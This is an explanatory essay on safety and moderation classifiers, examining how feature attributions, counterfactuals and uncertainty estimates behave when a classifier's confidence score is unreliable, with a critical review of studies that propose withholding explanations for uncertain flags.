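# Explaining a classifier's flags when its confidence is unreliable

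## Flags, confidence scores and explanations

A safety classifier is a model that labels content as allowed or not allowed under a set of rules. Social platforms run them on posts and images, and companies that offer AI chat services run them on users' requests and the chat model's answers. When the classifier's output suggests that an item may break a rule, the item is flagged and then blocked, removed or reviewed by a person. The classifier usually gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 with its decision. Review tools often add an explanation, for instance by highlighting the words in a post that raised the score.

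An explanation of a flag shows the reviewer why the classifier flagged the item, but not how likely the flag is to be right. This matters little when the classifier is nearly always right, but a good deal when its confidence is low or its confidence score is unreliable. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, warns that explaining a highly uncertain prediction may convey false confidence and lead people to rely on a doubtful result. Designers of review tools therefore have to decide what to do with the explanation in those cases.

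### The path of a flag

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two separate systems that handle posts on Facebook and Instagram. A model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech or graphic violence. Enforcement software then uses that prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team. A new classifier may have low confidence about what breaks the rules, so reviewers make the final decision, and the technology learns from it.

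The software acts on a prediction when its score is above a set threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down, and said that Meta would make fewer mistaken removals but catch less bad content. A platform can also set two thresholds. It might, for example, remove everything that scores above 0.95 and send items that score between 0.6 and 0.95 to human reviewers. The reviewers then see mainly the items on which the classifier is unsure, so they read explanations mainly for the flags where an explanation is most likely to mislead.

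In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* described a phased move to more advanced AI systems, each of which takes over only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. People still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, including the final ruling on appeals against disabled accounts.

An AI chat service may flag a single request or a whole history of conversations. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools check prompts, outputs and uploads in ChatGPT, among other things. The usual result is a warning or a blocked answer, and bans are rare. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer process for possible violence. Classifiers and other automated tools pick out accounts and conversations, and trained reviewers then read the flagged activity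 together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. OpenAI says it uses reviewers because automated systems can detect signals of concern without capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, send it on for closer review or find a violation. A user found in violation can lose the account and can appeal. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

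Other flags take effect before any person sees them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that classifiers check every user request to two of the company's models and everything the models read, including search results, files and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag. Depending on the classifier, the flagged request either goes to a less capable model, with a notice to the user, or gets no answer.

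A person may then review the decision only on appeal. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but appeals were only 3.5% of bans and people who appeal are not a random sample, so the figures do not show what share of all bans were wrong. They also do not separate bans that began with a classifier from the rest.

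### What each reader wants from an explanation

According to Cresswell, an explanation lets a reviewer who must accept or overrule a flag follow the model's reasoning and compare it with their own expertise. In a long conversation, the reviewer also wants to know which passage matters, which rule it may break, and have some indication of how much weight the flag deserves. Highlighted words help the reviewer find the passage but provide little else.

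A person who is flagged first wants to know about the flag, and then wants a reason they can act on. In June 2026, Anthropic drew criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests made to its most capable model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company had changed course and would inform the people affected. Anthropic advises users to edit the message and try again, which is easier if they can tell what in the message set off the classifier. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states that the company may give users details and reasons for an enforcement decision, and may reassess the case based on anything they add on appeal. Without a reason, users can only guess what to add. Laws in some places require platforms to give reasons.

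Explanations of wrong flags are also useful to the engineers who maintain the classifier, because they can show what is wrong with it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested explanations on several tasks: deciding whether to trust a prediction, choosing between models, improving a poor classifier, and finding out why a classifier shouldn't be trusted. The last two are engineers' tasks. If a classifier reacts to the word "kill" whatever the context, an explanation that ranks "kill" highest shows the engineer this fault, but it may also persuade a reviewer that the post is a threat.

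### Methods of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. For a text the parts are usually words. Most of the mathematics comes from the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of words in a text and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

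$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the output when word $i$ is added to the words in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. So the formula gives the average change in the output when word $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the words can be added one at a time.

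Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among attributions that add up a contribution from each feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions plus a base value must equal the model's output (local accuracy). A feature absent from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, its attribution must not fall. Their method, SHAP, approximates the values because an exact calculation must go through every subset of the words, and the number of subsets doubles with each added word.

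The user of the formula must decide what it means for a word to be absent. The software might delete the word or replace it with an average over other texts, and this choice changes the numbers. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution depends on such assumptions and that researchers should report them with the result. They also warn against reading an attribution as a cause, because most methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, not the effect of changing the feature in the world.

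LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input and runs the classifier on each one. For text, it alters the copies by leaving words out. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most, and presents that model's weights as the explanation. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

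Integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-zero input, to the actual input, and adds up how steeply the output responds to each feature along the way. The resulting attributions sum to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5.

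A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that an income 10% higher would have been enough. Its experiments use the nearest training example with a different label, which guarantees that the counterfactual is a realistic case. A guard model, a safety classifier built on a language model, can produce a written rationale, which explains the decision in sentences and usually cites a rule.

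### A toy classifier

Suppose a threat classifier counts three words and ignores everything else. It starts from a bias of −2.0, adds 2.6 for each "kill" and 1.4 for each "you", and subtracts 0.5 for each "presentation". The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the sum $z$ into a confidence score, and the classifier flags any post that scores 0.5 or more.

| | "Kill you" | "Kill presentation" |
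|---|---|---|
| Bias | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| kill | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| you | +1.4 | |
| presentation | | −0.5 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Confidence score | 0.88 | 0.52 |

The classifier flags both posts. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a word's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its count in the text and its count in the reference. With an empty text as the reference, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give "kill" +2.6 in each post. A reviewer comparing the posts sees the word highlighted with the same strength in both and cannot tell from the highlights that the second flag is almost a coin toss.

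The bias and the attributions add up to 0.1 for the second post, so the information is there, but a display of coloured words leaves out the bias. A reviewer who did the sum would only recover the score, which the tool could have shown directly. Using a different scale does not help much either. Shapley values computed on the score itself, instead of on the sum behind it, are 0.53 for "kill" in the first post and 0.49 in the second. Using a different reference lowers the word's attribution equally in both posts. If the average text contains "kill" 0.1 times, the attribution is 2.34 in each.

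The attribution here is both faithful and stable. Faithfulness is how well an explanation identifies what the model used, and +2.6 is the weight the model applies to "kill". Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and the number on "kill" stays the same when someone adds other words. Better attributions would not resolve the doubt about whether the output is right, because an attribution only divides that output among the words in the input.

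Counterfactuals do somewhat better on this example. One more "presentation" lowers the second post's score from 0.52 to 0.40 and removes the flag, while the first post would need five. The size of the smallest change therefore roughly indicates how close a case is to the threshold. Being close to the threshold indicates real doubt only if the score is reliable.

### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

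Calling 0.52 a coin toss assumes that the score matches the chance of being right. Calibration is the name for that match. In a calibrated classifier, 80% of the flags scored 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score $s$:

$$P(\text{flag correct} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

Calibration is a property of a group of flags, so nobody can judge it from a single flag. To check it, people have to label a sample of flags with similar scores and count how many were right. Cresswell notes that the softmax outputs of neural networks, the usual basis for confidence scores, are unreliable because of miscalibration. Only measurement can show how miscalibrated a particular safety classifier is.

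Calibration doesn't determine how useful a score is to a reviewer. If 30% of the items in a stream break the rules, a classifier that gives every item a 0.3 chance of breaking them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer find the items that do. If a classifier instead scores every correct flag 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, its calibration is very poor, but its error ranking (the placing of wrong decisions below right ones) is perfect, and a reviewer could find every wrong flag by starting with those scored 0.95.

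Even a calibrated score of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the case itself, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more data could reduce it. A classifier might be uncertain about "kill presentation" for either reason. The two words may be so ambiguous without context that human readers would also disagree about them. Or the training data may have included too little office talk, in which case a few hundred more examples would resolve the uncertainty.

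The score of a single model does not distinguish these. A common approach is to train several models for the same task, for example on different random samples of the data, and to look at how far they disagree. The measure is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5. For $M$ models with outputs $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and mean $\bar p$, the total splits into two parts:

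$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average doubt within each model. The epistemic part is what remains, and it is zero when the models agree.

Suppose three models each give a probability of 0.5. Each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does their mean, so the uncertainty is 1 bit aleatoric and 0 bits epistemic. Now suppose the models give 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The mean is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but the individual entropies are 0.29, 1 and 0.29 bits. Their average, about 0.52 bits, is the aleatoric part, and the other 0.48 bits are epistemic. A review tool that shows only the mean shows 0.5 in both cases, but the first flag needs review by a person who can see the context, while the second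 needs more training data and, in the meantime, review by a person.

The split has a weakness that matters for safety work, because the epistemic term measures only disagreement among these particular models, and models trained on the same data can share the same gap. If all three give 0.95 to a piece of slang that was not in their training data, the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

### Three cases that are easy to confuse

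People say that a classifier's confidence is unreliable in at least three situations, and a remedy for one can be useless in another.

The classifier may report low confidence, as the toy classifier does with 0.52 for "kill presentation". If the classifier is calibrated, the score is a fair description of the odds. Software can respond to a low score by sending the item to a reviewer or changing what the reviewer sees.

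The classifier's confidence may also be too high. Suppose the toy classifier runs on a gaming forum where players often tell each other "kill you", and it scores each of these posts 0.88. The platform has people label a hundred of them, and only forty turn out to be threats. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the content the classifier learned from and the content it now classifies. A rule that applies only to low scores will miss all hundred posts. But the platform can use the labels to correct the scores, for instance by treating 0.88 on that forum as 0.40.

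In the remaining case, nobody knows how reliable the confidence scores are, because nobody has checked them or those who did have not published the results. Child safety has been in this position for years. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images, and that OpenAI made a rare move in November 2026 when it published evaluation details for its own. A published evaluation still covers only the content in the test. The owner of the gaming forum was in this third case before anyone labelled those hundred posts, and nothing on the screen showed it.

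A platform can handle the explanation of an uncertain flag in four ways. Its review tool can withhold the explanation, as Zhu and colleagues propose for predictions with high epistemic uncertainty. The tool can show the explanation with a margin of error for each word's score. It can instead explain the uncertainty by pointing to whatever in the item makes the prediction uncertain. Or the platform can give reasons for every flag, however uncertain, on the grounds that a person who has lost a post or an account needs reasons they can contest.

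## Withholding the explanation of an uncertain flag

An explanation of a flag describes the classifier, and only indirectly the post. The toy classifier gives the word "kill" a weight of +2.6 whether or not the post is a threat. A reviewer can learn about the post from that weight only to the extent that the classifier learned its weights from real threats and real harmless posts, so that a high weight reflects how people word threats.

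Where the training data are thin, the weights lose this connection. Suppose the training set contained almost no posts about office life. Many different weights for "presentation" would then fit the data about equally well, so the classifier's weight would depend on accidents of training, such as the random starting values or which few examples were sampled. An attribution for "kill presentation" would report that weight correctly, but a second training run might have produced quite a different one. Zhu and colleagues argue for this reason that explanations may be irrelevant where a model is epistemically uncertain, and that software should reject them there.

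Such an explanation can still help the reviewer. If "kill" is the only highlighted word in "kill presentation", the reviewer can see that the flag depends on one word used figuratively, and can dismiss it. The argument does show that the highlighting is no evidence of a threat, but the flag is no evidence either, because the same accidents of training produced the score. Anyone who accepts the argument should distrust both, and a tool that hides the explanation but keeps the flag removes a clue that the flag is weak. Zhu and colleagues partly address this problem by treating the uncertainty itself as an explanation. They would tell the user that the prediction came from a model that lacks training.

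The argument also depends on a review tool being able to find the flags for which the training data were thin. The tool has only an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to go by, and most of the research is about the empirical question of whether high estimates identify bad explanations.

### The protocol

Zhu and colleagues propose that the software check epistemic uncertainty first. If it is above a threshold, the software shows neither an attribution nor a counterfactual. If it is below the threshold, the choice between them depends on aleatoric uncertainty. When aleatoric uncertainty is high, the item probably lies in a region with plenty of data but mixed classes. Attributions there tend to be unstable and to need many features, but a small change can reverse the decision, so the software shows a counterfactual. When both kinds of uncertainty are low, the classes are well separated and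 a short attribution should be stable, so the software shows one.

In moderation, a slur in a language the training set barely covers would get no explanation. A post like "I'll kill you lol", which annotators might label either way, would get a counterfactual, such as the most similar training post they labelled as allowed. An explicit threat of a familiar kind would get highlighted words.

### What the tests of the protocol measured

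Zhu and colleagues used ten small tabular datasets, of 150 to 596 rows each, and the MNIST handwritten digits. On each tabular dataset they trained a classifier that predicts from the labels of the seven nearest training examples. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty in several ways, including from conflict among the neighbours' labels, distances to the centre of each class, and the entropy of an ensemble. They then checked whether ranking items by uncertainty matched ranking them by explanation quality.

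For a counterfactual, quality meant closeness to the original item. For a SHAP attribution $\phi$, it meant stability, which they measured by the largest change in the attribution relative to the change in the input, within a small radius $\epsilon$ of the item $x$:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

A high $L$ means an unstable attribution. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations, which run from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). If the protocol is right, aleatoric uncertainty should correlate negatively with the distance to the counterfactual and positively with $L$. Each arrow shows how a correlation changed when the researchers dropped the 30% of items with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

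| Dataset | Distance, neighbours | Distance, centres | Distance, ensemble | Instability, neighbours | Instability, centres | Instability, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | −0.83 | −0.52 | −0.29 | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.28 → 0.37 | 0.36 → 0.07 |
| Ecoli | −0.53 | −0.21 | −0.13 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.08 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.39 |
| Glass | −0.55 | −0.27 | 0.15 | 0.36 → 0.53 | 0.19 → 0.33 | 0.14 → 0.11 |
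| Heart | −0.79 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 0.21 → 0.48 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| Ionosphere | −0.61 | −0.04 | 0.30 | −0.30 → 0.18 | 0.05 → 0.11 | 0.15 → 0.30 |
| Iris | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.50 | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.33 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.17 |
| Liver | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.11 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.32 |
| Parkinson | −0.89 | −0.66 | −0.69 | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.41 → 0.32 |
| Sonar | −0.82 | −0.32 | −0.07 | −0.15 → −0.05 | 0.05 → 0.19 | 0.22 → 0.17 |
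| Wine | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.31 → 0.52 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.39 |

The strongest correlations, in the first column, follow almost directly from the definitions. The neighbour-based estimate is high when nearby training examples carry conflicting labels, and the counterfactual is the nearest training example with a different label, so it is close when such examples are nearby. The ensemble estimate doesn't have this built-in link, and its correlations are much weaker and have the wrong sign on Glass and Ionosphere. The counterfactual figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data. The paper marks even the −0.04 on Ionosphere as statistically significant, presumably because it pools the splits of the same 351 rows.

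The stability results come from only five runs per dataset, because SHAP is slow. Most of the correlations are positive but modest. If the epistemically uncertain items are where the estimates go wrong, dropping them should strengthen the correlations. With the neighbour-based estimate, the correlation rose on eight of the ten datasets and stayed the same on two. With the ensemble estimate, it rose on four, fell on five and stayed the same on one. The benefit therefore depends on the uncertainty measure, and it is least clear for ensembles, which are common for neural classifiers.

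All these figures concern aleatoric uncertainty, and so the choice between a counterfactual and an attribution. For the rejection step, Zhu and colleagues mainly show single examples. On the Glass dataset, they took the test item with the highest epistemic uncertainty. SHAP ranked its barium content and refractive index as the most important features, and a plot of those two features showed that the item lay far from the training data. For MNIST, they trained a network on only 2,000 of the 60,000 training images to limit its performance, and again took the most uncertain test image. Its counterfactual did not help in understanding the prediction. They also plot how many explanations the software would reject at each threshold, but they don't compare the quality of the rejected explanations with that of the rest. The two extreme examples make the proposal plausible, but they don't show that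 a threshold can separate good explanations from bad ones in ordinary cases.

### Explanation stability at three levels of uncertainty

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) supply much of the missing comparison in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They measure epistemic uncertainty by how much predictions vary across an ensemble, and generate an explanation only for items whose uncertainty is below a threshold. Their main experiments use four tabular datasets (Wine Quality, Dry Bean, Rice and Ecoli), five types of model and several attribution methods.

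To compare individual items, they trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on each of the three larger datasets. They sorted the test items by uncertainty into three equal groups and drew 50 from each. They then computed SHAP attributions for each item and for copies with a little random noise added. They compared the resulting feature rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of feature pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. Explanations were most stable for items with low uncertainty on all three datasets and at every noise level. They were somewhat less stable for items with medium uncertainty and much less stable for those with high uncertainty.

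This is reasonable evidence for the gate, but a difference between group averages doesn't show how many good explanations a platform would lose. To measure this loss, Mikriukov and colleagues took 500 test items per dataset, altered them at ten noise levels, and pooled the resulting 5,000 cases. They called an explanation stable if $\tau$ was at least 0.7. For Wine Quality, which has 11 features, this means at most 8 of the 55 pairs of features change order. The next table gives their results in percent. "Shown" is the share of displayed explanations that are stable (precision), and "kept" is the share of all stable explanations that the gate still displays (recall).

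| Withheld | Wine Quality: shown | Wine Quality: kept | Dry Bean: shown | Dry Bean: kept | Rice: shown | Rice: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 100 | 81 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| 10 | 64.8 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 98.7 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| 30 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 98.9 | 85.4 | 99.8 | 79.7 |
| 50 | 73.5 | 57.0 | 99.6 | 61.4 | 100 | 57.0 |
| 70 | 78.8 | 36.7 | 100 | 37.0 | 100 | 34.2 |
| 90 | 93.2 | 14.4 | 100 | 12.3 | 100 | 11.4 |

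The top row follows from the others. If the gate withholds a share $\nu$ of explanations, with precision $P$ and recall $R$, then the explanations that are both displayed and stable make up $(1-\nu)P$ of the total. They also make up $bR$, where $b$ is the share that was stable before any withholding. Therefore

$$b = \frac{(1-\nu)P}{R} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.735}{0.570} \approx 0.645$$

for Wine Quality at 50%, and the other rows for that dataset give the same value to within rounding.

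With no gate, a reviewer of Wine Quality predictions would have seen a stable explanation 64.5% of the time. Withholding half of the explanations raises this to 73.5% but discards 43% of the stable ones. About 55% of the withheld explanations are stable. Withholding only the most uncertain tenth barely improves the rate, because about 62% of that tenth is stable, close to the 64.5% in the whole set.

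The gate works best on Dry Bean. Withholding a tenth of the explanations raises the stable share of those still shown from 81% to 89% and removes only 1.3% of the stable ones, so about nine in ten of the withheld explanations were unstable. On Rice, about two in three were unstable. After the gate withholds about a third of the explanations on these two datasets, withholding more mostly removes stable ones, because few unstable ones are left.

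Mikriukov and colleagues explain the difference by how much the uncertainty varies between items. On Dry Bean and Rice, the forest is very uncertain about a few items and hardly uncertain about the rest, so a threshold can separate them. On Wine Quality, it is moderately uncertain about most items, which the researchers attribute to label noise, since the classes come from people's subjective quality scores. Content moderation labels also come from people's judgements, often contested ones, so Wine Quality may be the better guide to what a platform should expect. That is a guess based on one shared property, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on flags.

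The gate did worse still on Wine Quality with a different model and method, a small neural network explained by LIME. Mean stability was 0.747 with every explanation shown, 0.725 with half withheld and 0.722 with 70% withheld. The drop is small compared with the spread between items, but withholding explanations was supposed to raise stability. On Dry Bean and Rice, LIME's stability did rise as the gate withheld more explanations.

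### Problems with the inference

Mikriukov and colleagues also report strongly negative correlations between uncertainty and stability for nearly every combination of dataset, model and attribution method. These correlations are less impressive than they sound. For each combination, the researchers took up to 100 items, altered them with increasing strength, and averaged uncertainty and stability over all items at each strength. The correlation between those averages is therefore calculated from seven points for ordinary noise and three or four for deliberate attacks on the model. With three points and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. It falls below −0.6, the researchers' mark for a strong association, if the three averages come in exactly the expected order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

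More data points wouldn't remove the main problem, which is that noise both makes predictions more uncertain and changes explanations. The averages therefore move together even if, at any one noise level, the uncertain items have explanations no worse than the others. A gate in a review tool has to distinguish between individual flags. The same objection applies to the correlation of −1.0 on photographs of tomato leaves, which the researchers offer as confirmation outside tabular data. It also applies, though less strongly, to the precision and recall figures. The 5,000 pooled cases behind them consist of ten versions of each item, so the gate gets credit for ranking heavily altered versions above lightly altered ones. The objection doesn't apply to the comparison of three groups, which uses the uncertainty of the unaltered items.

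Stability is only a stand-in for what a reviewer needs, because an unstable attribution can be accurate. If the model treats two nearly identical posts very differently, faithful explanations of them must differ too. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness separately. They took the 50 items with the lowest uncertainty, the 50 with the highest and 50 chosen at random. For each item, they replaced the top one to five features by SHAP score with the median values from the training data and measured the squared change in the model's log-odds, the quantity $z$ that the toy classifier feeds into the logistic function. The change was much larger for the items with low uncertainty, and they conclude that explanations of uncertain predictions miss the features that matter.

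Another possible reason for this result is that predictions near the decision boundary have log-odds close to zero, so removing a word tends to change them less. Suppose a linear classifier with no bias scores two posts. The words in the first contribute +2.0, +1.5 and +0.5, for log-odds of 4.0 and a score of 0.98. The words in the second contribute +0.3 and +0.1, for log-odds of 0.4 and a score of 0.60. Removing the top word changes the log-odds by 2.0 in the first post and 0.3 in the second, and the squared changes are 4.0 and 0.09. By this test, the explanation of the second post looks more than forty times worse, although both attributions are exact.

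The uncertain items in the experiment probably lie near the boundary. If every tree in a forest votes 0 or 1 and a share $p$ votes 1, the variance of the votes is $p(1-p)$, which depends only on the average score and is largest at $p = 0.5$. Trees with up to 15 levels, like these, often give votes at or near 0 or 1, so this measure of epistemic uncertainty overlaps with closeness to the threshold. A fairer test would compare how much removing the top SHAP features matters with how much removing random features from the same items does. The experiment's random group consists of random items, so it doesn't provide that comparison.

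In a further experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues added columns of random noise to each dataset, retrained the models and measured how much of the total attribution went to the real features. Explanations of uncertain predictions gave more weight to the noise. The researchers count this as a sign of poor explanations, but if the model did use the noise columns for those predictions, the explanations are faithful. In that case, the result supports the premise that a model's behaviour in uncertain regions is partly an accident of training, and an engineer would want to see the explanation.

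### Tests on text classifiers

Neither group of researchers used text, let alone posts for moderation. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) come closest in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*. They trained five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, on two sentiment tasks and on HateXplain, a set of social media posts in which annotators labelled hate speech and marked the words that showed it. They computed highlights with four gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs each model repeatedly with random parts switched off.

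The study measured plausibility, or how well the highlights matched the words that annotators had marked. On the hate speech posts, uncertainty and plausibility were positively correlated for every model and every method, from 0.21 to 0.57 on unaltered text, so the highlights tended to match the annotators' better when the model was less certain. One of the two sentiment tasks also gave positive correlations, of about 0.2. The other, with 62 annotated test sentences, mostly gave the negative correlations that would be expected if uncertain predictions had less plausible explanations.

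Withholding highlights when this classifier was uncertain would have tended to hide the ones that reviewers would find most sensible. This result does not refute the argument for withholding, because plausible highlights can be unfaithful, marking words that a person would pick but the model did not use. Marjanović and colleagues also counted only correct predictions, and their dropout measure may not have isolated epistemic uncertainty, since it gave much the same correlations as the plain entropy of the output. But theirs is the only one of these tests on content that a platform might flag, and it does not support withholding.

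We can also test the premise by moving a classifier to unfamiliar text and seeing whether its explanations become less faithful. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on one set of reviews and tested it on others, for example training on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and testing on film reviews. They measured faithfulness by how much the prediction changed when they removed the words the explanation highlighted. They expected faithfulness to fall on the unfamiliar reviews, but in many cases the scores rose.

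Chrysostomou and Aletras also scored random highlights, and those scores rose on unfamiliar text too. For the model trained on Yelp, removing the words picked by DeepLift, an attribution method, scored 0.16 on Yelp and 0.21 and 0.23 on two sets of film reviews. Removing random words scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift's lead over chance was 0.04 each time, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the model being easier to disturb on film reviews. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method on unfamiliar text only if it beats random highlights. Some methods did not. For a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and applied to grocery reviews, random words scored 0.27, DeepLift 0.25 and plain attention weights 0.22. Attention weights scaled by their gradients scored 0.51 there and beat random highlights in every test.

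*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) uses the same pairs of datasets and compares ordinary classifiers with ones trained for robustness and guided by explanations. It reports more faithful explanations on familiar text than on unfamiliar text, as the argument predicts, except for Yelp. Together, the two papers suggest that unfamiliar text can make explanations worse, but that the attribution method and training procedure matter at least as much. Both compare whole datasets, so neither shows that an uncertainty estimate could identify the individual posts with bad explanations.

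### Confident predictions with bad explanations

A gate based only on uncertainty passes every confident prediction, including the harmless gaming posts that the toy classifier scored 0.88. Posts with deliberate misspellings may also get past it. Marjanović and colleagues replaced letters with digits and symbols, a common way to evade filters. On a sentiment task, BERT's accuracy fell steeply while both measures of uncertainty hardly rose, and on the hate speech posts the replacements reduced uncertainty. They suggest that the training data already contained such spellings, so the altered posts resembled what the models had been trained on.

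An explanation can be arbitrary even when the prediction is right and every member of an ensemble agrees on it. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compares text classifiers that make the same predictions and finds that their attributions rank the words differently. Suppose three classifiers all score a post 0.95, one because of "kill", one because of "you" and one because of the name of a game. Because their outputs agree, the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero, and the gate lets through whichever explanation the platform computes. *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) describes a similar problem with explanations written as if-then rules, which can contradict each other for neighbouring items although the model's outputs are stable.

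SHAP and LIME have an additional weakness because they run the classifier on altered copies of the item. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that common classifiers for tables and images are badly calibrated on such copies. An ordinary post with half its words removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the attribution depends on the scores for both versions. Low uncertainty about the original post therefore doesn't show that the explanation is reliable. Their remedy, ReCalX, rescales the model's outputs on the altered copies, with a separate correction for each level of alteration. It leaves the original predictions unchanged and, in their experiments, made the explanations more robust.

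In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of scores for deciding when to withhold an explanation. They called an explanation good if it was faithful, stable and plausible, and tested how well each score separates good explanations from bad ones. Their measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance. The confidence of the prediction had an AUROC of 0.62 on a medical dataset about breast cancer surgery and 0.58 on census data. On a dataset that distinguishes sleep from waking, its AUROC was 0.24, which means that confident predictions usually had the worse explanations.

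Stradiotti and colleagues then had five people rate each of 1,050 SHAP explanations for predictions of whether a shot in a football match would become a goal. Confidence scored 0.46 at picking out the explanations that people found good. Similarity to the training data, the closest of these measures to thin data, scored 0.39. The ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The study also did not test disagreement within an ensemble, which a defender of the gate could call the best candidate. On the three earlier datasets, where faithfulness and stability also counted, similarity to the training data did slightly better than chance, scoring 0.61 for breast cancer surgery, 0.63 for the census data and 0.54 for sleep.

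### Replies in defence of a gate

Defenders can answer that the gate is meant only to catch explanations of highly uncertain predictions, which are often bad, and that a platform can combine it with other checks because explanations that pass may also be bad. The Dry Bean results show that the gate can work well when a few items stand out as very uncertain. Mikriukov and colleagues add that the right threshold differs between datasets, so a platform that withholds half of its explanations by default has misused the method.

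They also propose using the gate when every item needs an explanation. The software can then use a method that needs little computation for the certain predictions and a more thorough one for the uncertain ones. Monte Carlo dropout needs about 50 runs of the model to estimate uncertainty, while LIME needs about 5,000 to explain one prediction, so the estimate adds only around 1% to the computation needed to explain every item.

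Routing uncertain items to a more thorough explanation method would suit a platform that must give every user a reason, but the experiments test withholding and not routing, so they don't show that the thorough method explains uncertain items better. It should help when the approximation is at fault, for instance if SHAP has sampled too few combinations of words. It can't help when the model itself is erratic. For the random forests, Mikriukov and colleagues used a version of SHAP that calculates exact Shapley values for trees, so more computation would not have changed the results, but the explanations of uncertain predictions were still unstable.

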